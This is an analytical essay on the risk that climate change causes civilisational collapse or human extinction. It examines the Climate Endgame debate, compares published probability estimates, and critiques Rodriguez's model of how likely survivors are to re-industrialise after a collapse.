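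The evidence linking climate change to war is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. According to Halstead, scholars agree that climate has so far mattered much less in starting civil wars than poverty and weak government, but they disagree strongly about the future. He thinks climate change would most plausibly lead to war between states if failed harvests caused a civil war that drew in a neighbour. He finds it hard to see how this could lead to war between the United States and China or Russia. He considers war between India and Pakistan more plausible, though he expects other disputes to matter more even there.

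A war between those two could kill far more people than the failed harvests that helped to cause it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that more than 2 billion people could die, mostly of hunger, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Another team of modellers expects much less smoke. Even with the larger amount, the sky would clear within about a decade. The survivors could then farm again, although in a climate that was still warming.

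### The dispute over Climate Endgame

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that scientists have neglected the worst cases of climate change. They proposed a research programme on what they call extreme warming, 3 °C or more by 2100. They expect famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and ticks to cause the most deaths. They think a worldwide failure would probably begin in one region and spread through trade, finance and politics.

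They also describe "latent risk", which is close to Halstead's worry about rebuilding in a worse climate. Warming that a rich and peaceful world could cope with might be disastrous for people recovering from a nuclear war.

They estimate that about 30 million people now live where the annual average temperature is above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. By 2070, around 2 billion might, if emissions are fairly high, the population grows fast and no one migrates to escape the heat. Many of the affected countries already have weak governments.

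The other figure is the chance that the four largest maize suppliers all lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year, which rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues write that these suppliers grow 87% of the world's maize, but in the original study, by Michelle Tigchelaar and others, 87% is their share of exports. Tigchelaar and others also calculated the 86% on the assumption that breeders do not produce more heat-tolerant maize. Much of the increase probably comes from lower average yields, which would make a loss of 10% from today's level normal.

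Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied later in 2022 in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that researchers neglect them. About half of the scenario mentions in the impact volumes of recent IPCC reports refer to the highest-emission pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie thought the pathway behind the figure of 2 billion people was implausible too, because it assumes heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy in 2100.

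They considered 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 a more realistic high-end range. Studies estimate the resulting damage at about 2 to 15% of the world's income in 2100, with income per person still more than doubling in most countries.

Later projections have supported them on emissions, since the central estimates of warming under current policies are now 2.7 or 2.8 °C. But the amount of warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide would cause is also uncertain. Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that each doubling of carbon dioxide brings more than 4.5 °C of warming. The upper end of Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 3.4 °C, which Kemp and colleagues classify as extreme.

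The income figures are weaker evidence against collapse than they look. Economists usually start with a growth rate and subtract climate damage from it. Models built this way assume that the economy keeps working, so they cannot show whether it would collapse. Halstead, who trusts these models more than he used to, accepts that they leave out abrupt climate changes and do not explicitly model harm to growth itself.

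Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a bad way to measure research on catastrophe. I think they are right, because a paper on wheat yields under very high emissions adds to the count even if it doesn't mention how a government would respond to a food shortage. They also objected that most studies stop at 2100, although warming continues after that.

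Burgess and colleagues had also warned that apocalyptic forecasts can lead to cruel or rash policies, such as forced sterilisation in the 1970s. Another of their examples is Sri Lanka, which banned synthetic fertiliser and pesticides in 2021 over fears of pollution. Rice output fell by about a fifth within six months. This was one of several reasons the country ran out of foreign currency, and in July 2022 protesters drove out the president. These events followed the sequence in the causal diagram, though they began with a bad law instead of bad weather, and farmers kept farming throughout.

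The most widely reported figure since then comes from *Planetary Solvency*, a January 2025 report by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. It associates 3 °C of warming by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths. That number seems to define a category on a severity scale rather than come from a calculation about food or heat. Warming would also have to be much faster than currently projected to reach 3 °C by 2050. If 4 billion people died, around 5 billion would remain, and feeding them would require most of the world's farms to still be working.

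In his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp argues that ordinary people often did better after ancient states fell, partly because they could feed themselves without a state. He thinks a modern collapse would be worse because most people can no longer do that and governments now have nuclear weapons.

### What the probability estimates measure

Several people have put numbers on these dangers. The numbers differ enormously, partly because they are answers to different questions.

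Halstead built several models of the chance that warming kills everyone directly and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the chance that warming indirectly causes an existential catastrophe, mainly through war between great powers, was also on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. Existential catastrophes include extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse with no recovery.

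Estimates of this kind usually come from guessing the probability of each step in a chain of events and multiplying the guesses. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 30%, the chance that climate change triggers it is 1%, and the chance that the war ruins civilisation for good is 1%. The product is 3 in 100,000. If the last two guesses are each ten times too low, it becomes 3 in 1,000. Halstead warns that there is hardly any research on many of the steps.

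Neither of his figures fits Gowdy's forecast well. The direct estimate excludes a world where heat ends farming and a few million foragers survive, because humanity would not be extinct. The indirect estimate largely excludes it too, because it could happen without a war.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000. The figure is his considered judgement rather than a model's output, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that critics have called it too high.

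For the launch of MacAskill's book, the forecasting company Good Judgment put 22 climate questions to its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), they gave a 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, though perhaps not the only one. That is a thousand times the figure for direct extinction from Halstead, whose work supported the same book.

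Part of the gap comes from the word "necessary". If a drought led to a nuclear war and the war led to a fatal pandemic, climate change would count as necessary. But most of the forecasters saw no way for the species to die out, so a minority with high estimates may have produced much of the 1%. Small probabilities are also hard to express, so someone who thinks an event almost impossible may still write down 1%. The same people expected crop yields to rise over every period they considered, and I would trust them more on yields than on extinction.

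The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, the organisers rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what the others would say, which gave them a reason to stay close to the consensus.

According to Hadshar, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. A world of 5 million foragers would have a thousand times that many people, so it would not count as extinction. It would count as a catastrophe only if enough of the deaths came within five years, so a famine that took 80 years might never qualify.

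| Who | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead | Warming directly causes extinction, at any time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Warming indirectly causes an existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord | Climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Good Judgment | Extinction by 2100 that needed climate change to happen | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 from any cause | 9% |
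| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Catastrophe by 2100 from any cause | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% |

The experts' figures come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the same 1% to extinction from causes involving climate change, so the two groups can hardly both be right.

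Hadshar also lists the superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from particular causes: 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, leaving roughly 1 percentage point of the 9% total for everything else, including climate change. This is a rough guide, because the participants estimated the total separately and medians need not add up.

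The experts and superforecasters argued for months without agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the 38 short-term forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well, so the check gives no reason to prefer 9% to 20%.

Government assessments cover shorter periods. RAND (2024) assessed six global hazards for US emergency planners, including rapid and severe climate change, but only over the next 30 years. Most of the warming that could threaten farming would come later.

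None of these estimates gives the chance of a return to foraging. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that even the simpler estimates are unreliable because some dangers are so rare that they have left little evidence, some have no precedent, and some come from several threats acting together. A global collapse driven by climate change has no precedent and would involve many threats at once.

### Rodriguez's estimate of recovery

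Rodriguez studied what would happen after a catastrophe that left the survivors without industry or farming. She estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance that their descendants would industrialise again before dying out. This estimate applies only after such a collapse, so it is not a forecast that humanity will be fine.

She began with how long a farming world takes to develop industry. The first time took about 10,000 years. She treated the start of industry as a random event that is equally likely in any year, which gives

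P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

P(t) is the chance that industry begins within *t* years of farming, and *m* is the average wait. Her best guess for *m* was 10,000 years, which implies that industry would begin between 500 and 30,000 years after farming in 90% of re-run histories. She also used a pessimistic 90,000 years, in case Britain's industrialisation was extremely lucky.

The best guess contains a small error. She meant it to describe a world where half of all re-run histories industrialise as early as ours did, but with *m* at 10,000, the equation gives 63% after 10,000 years. For 50%, the average, *m*, would have to be about 14,400 years. The pessimistic case, where only a tenth industrialise that early, is about right.

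Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, so she multiplied the speed of progress by a factor for each.

| What differs the second time | Lowest factor | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1 | 2 |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method | 5 | 10 |
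| Distrust of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product | 2.7 | 90 |

So recovery would be about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. Dividing the average waits by these speedups gives 100 to 3,700 years for her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years for the pessimistic one.

Then she compared the wait with the risk of dying out. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall had used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that natural disasters probably have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If recovery takes *T* years on average and extinction takes *E* years, the chance that recovery comes first is

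E / (E + T)

With 870,000 for *E* and 33,000 for *T*, this comes to 96.3%. The difference from her 97% is trivial and seems to come from rounding the factor of 2.7 up to 3, which shortens the longest wait to 30,000 years and gives 96.7%. The other figures in her table fit the same rounding.

### Where the estimate is fragile

The factor for institutions and values affects the result most, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the product runs from 0.54 to 9, so a second industrial revolution might take longer than the first. She argues that institutions last well, since many modern ones go back to Rome or old religions. But those survived among farmers with towns and priests. It is hard to see how property law or the scientific method would survive several centuries of foraging in small bands.

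The extinction rate is also uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's caution that the figure of 1 in 870,000 ignores how natural threats might combine with the fragility of modern civilisation, though this matters less for foragers, who would live more as early humans did. A bigger problem is that the figure is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, in which every species except ours died out. Using only the record of *Homo sapiens*, the same researchers concluded that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

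| Average wait for industry | Chance of recovery if extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 years (best guess, lowest factors) | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 33,000 years (pessimistic, lowest factors) | 96% | 72% | 30% |
| 165,000 years (the same, with no help from institutions) | 84% | 34% | 8% |

All three extinction rates are upper bounds, so the right-hand columns are deliberately pessimistic. Still, changing two uncertain inputs shifts the result from near-certain recovery to probable extinction.

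Rodriguez assumes that scarce fuel would at worst halve the speed of recovery, because coal like Wyoming's and charcoal would still be available. Hoyle and Brown thought scarce fuel would stop recovery, which would make the chance of recovery zero. Someone who gives their view a 10% chance of being right therefore cannot put the chance of recovery above 90%. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggested a milder version, in which expensive fuel keeps economic growth so slow that population always catches up with it, as it did for most of history.

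Her shortest recovery time, 100 years, looks impossible if the survivors start as foragers. If five million people multiplied as fast as humanity has since 1800, they would number only about 12 million a century later, scattered over several continents. Another commenter guessed about 200 years, reasoning that people who knew aeroplanes were possible would work hard to get them. Two hundred years may be realistic for survivors who had kept their farms.

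Her claim that farming would return within years of the climate becoming suitable also seems too quick. Survivors with seed and some memory of farming could do it, but their great-grandchildren, with neither, would have to start from wild plants. Farming took several thousand years to replace foraging the first time.

### How much knowledge would last

Rodriguez puts a good deal of weight on the survival of books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper can last for centuries in dry air. But in a collapse involving extreme heat, these dry regions would be among the first that people left. Survivors would more likely be in the cool, wet north, where books rot.

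People can also lose a skill while examples of it are in plain view. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans could see the Pantheon for centuries but did not make concrete as good. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that such losses happen because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a craft improves only when a few surpass the teacher. A large population has enough exceptional pupils, but a small one may not, in which case its skills decay.

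This effect would be strongest in the first few generations, when the population was smallest and knowledge of industry was most valuable. Villagers would be most likely to retain knowledge they used every week, such as when to sow and why to boil water, and would have little reason to remember industrial skills such as boring a cylinder.

She worries less that survivors would deliberately reject technology. They might blame machines for the disaster, but a single group that disagreed could restart industry, and nobody could enforce a ban worldwide without advanced technology.

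### Adding a lasting change of climate

Rodriguez warned that her draft was out of date when she posted it. By then she had raised her estimate of the chance of stagnation, though she gave no new figure. The main reason was probably lasting heat. She wrote that people might be stuck for millennia if farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers.

Her own equations allow a rough one. Suppose heat rules out farming for *D* years before the wait for industry can even begin. The chance of surviving the delay is

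e^(−D/E)

which is 98.9% for 10,000 years and 89% for 100,000 years, with *E* at 870,000. In her model, then, foragers would probably outlast even a very long delay. Much of the warming from burning all the recoverable fuel would last for more than 10,000 years, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level. But if farming had failed at the peak, crops could probably grow again well before then, unless the clouds had also broken up.

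The delay would do more harm by destroying what the survivors had inherited. After 10,000 years the books would have decayed, most of the scrap would have rusted, and no one would remember property law. Every factor in her table would fall to 1 except the one for resources, which might stay at 0.5 because miners had already taken the easily reached coal and ore. The average wait would then be 20,000 years on her best guess and 180,000 on the pessimistic one. Including the delay, the chance of recovery would be about 97% and 82% respectively.

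So lasting heat makes the outcome worse but not hopeless, if foragers in a hot world are as hardy as the genus *Homo* has been. That assumption is the weakest one here, because heat severe enough to rule out farming would probably destroy much of the wild food too, and the 1 in 870,000 figure would then no longer be justified.

### How much one case can settle

The 10,000-year wait comes from a single industrial revolution. If industry starts at random, that one case is consistent, at 90% confidence, with an average wait of anywhere from about 3,300 to 195,000 years. Rodriguez's best guess and pessimistic guess both lie inside that range, so we cannot choose between them from history alone.

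A selection effect adds to the uncertainty, because only people in a history where industry began can do this calculation. Even if most re-run histories never got beyond ploughs and sailing ships, those who industrialised would look back on a wait of some thousands of years and might think it was normal.

The random-event assumption is probably too pessimistic in one respect. It gives the farmers of 8000 BC the same yearly chance of inventing a steam engine as the Dutch of 1650, who had far more people, more metal, and printed books. The chance surely rises as those build up, so a second farming world that reached the Dutch level would probably not have to wait another 10,000 years. Rome and Song China are counterexamples, since both had much of what seems necessary and neither industrialised. But two failures and one success over about 2,000 years would suggest that a society at that level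 waits centuries or a few thousand years, not tens of thousands.
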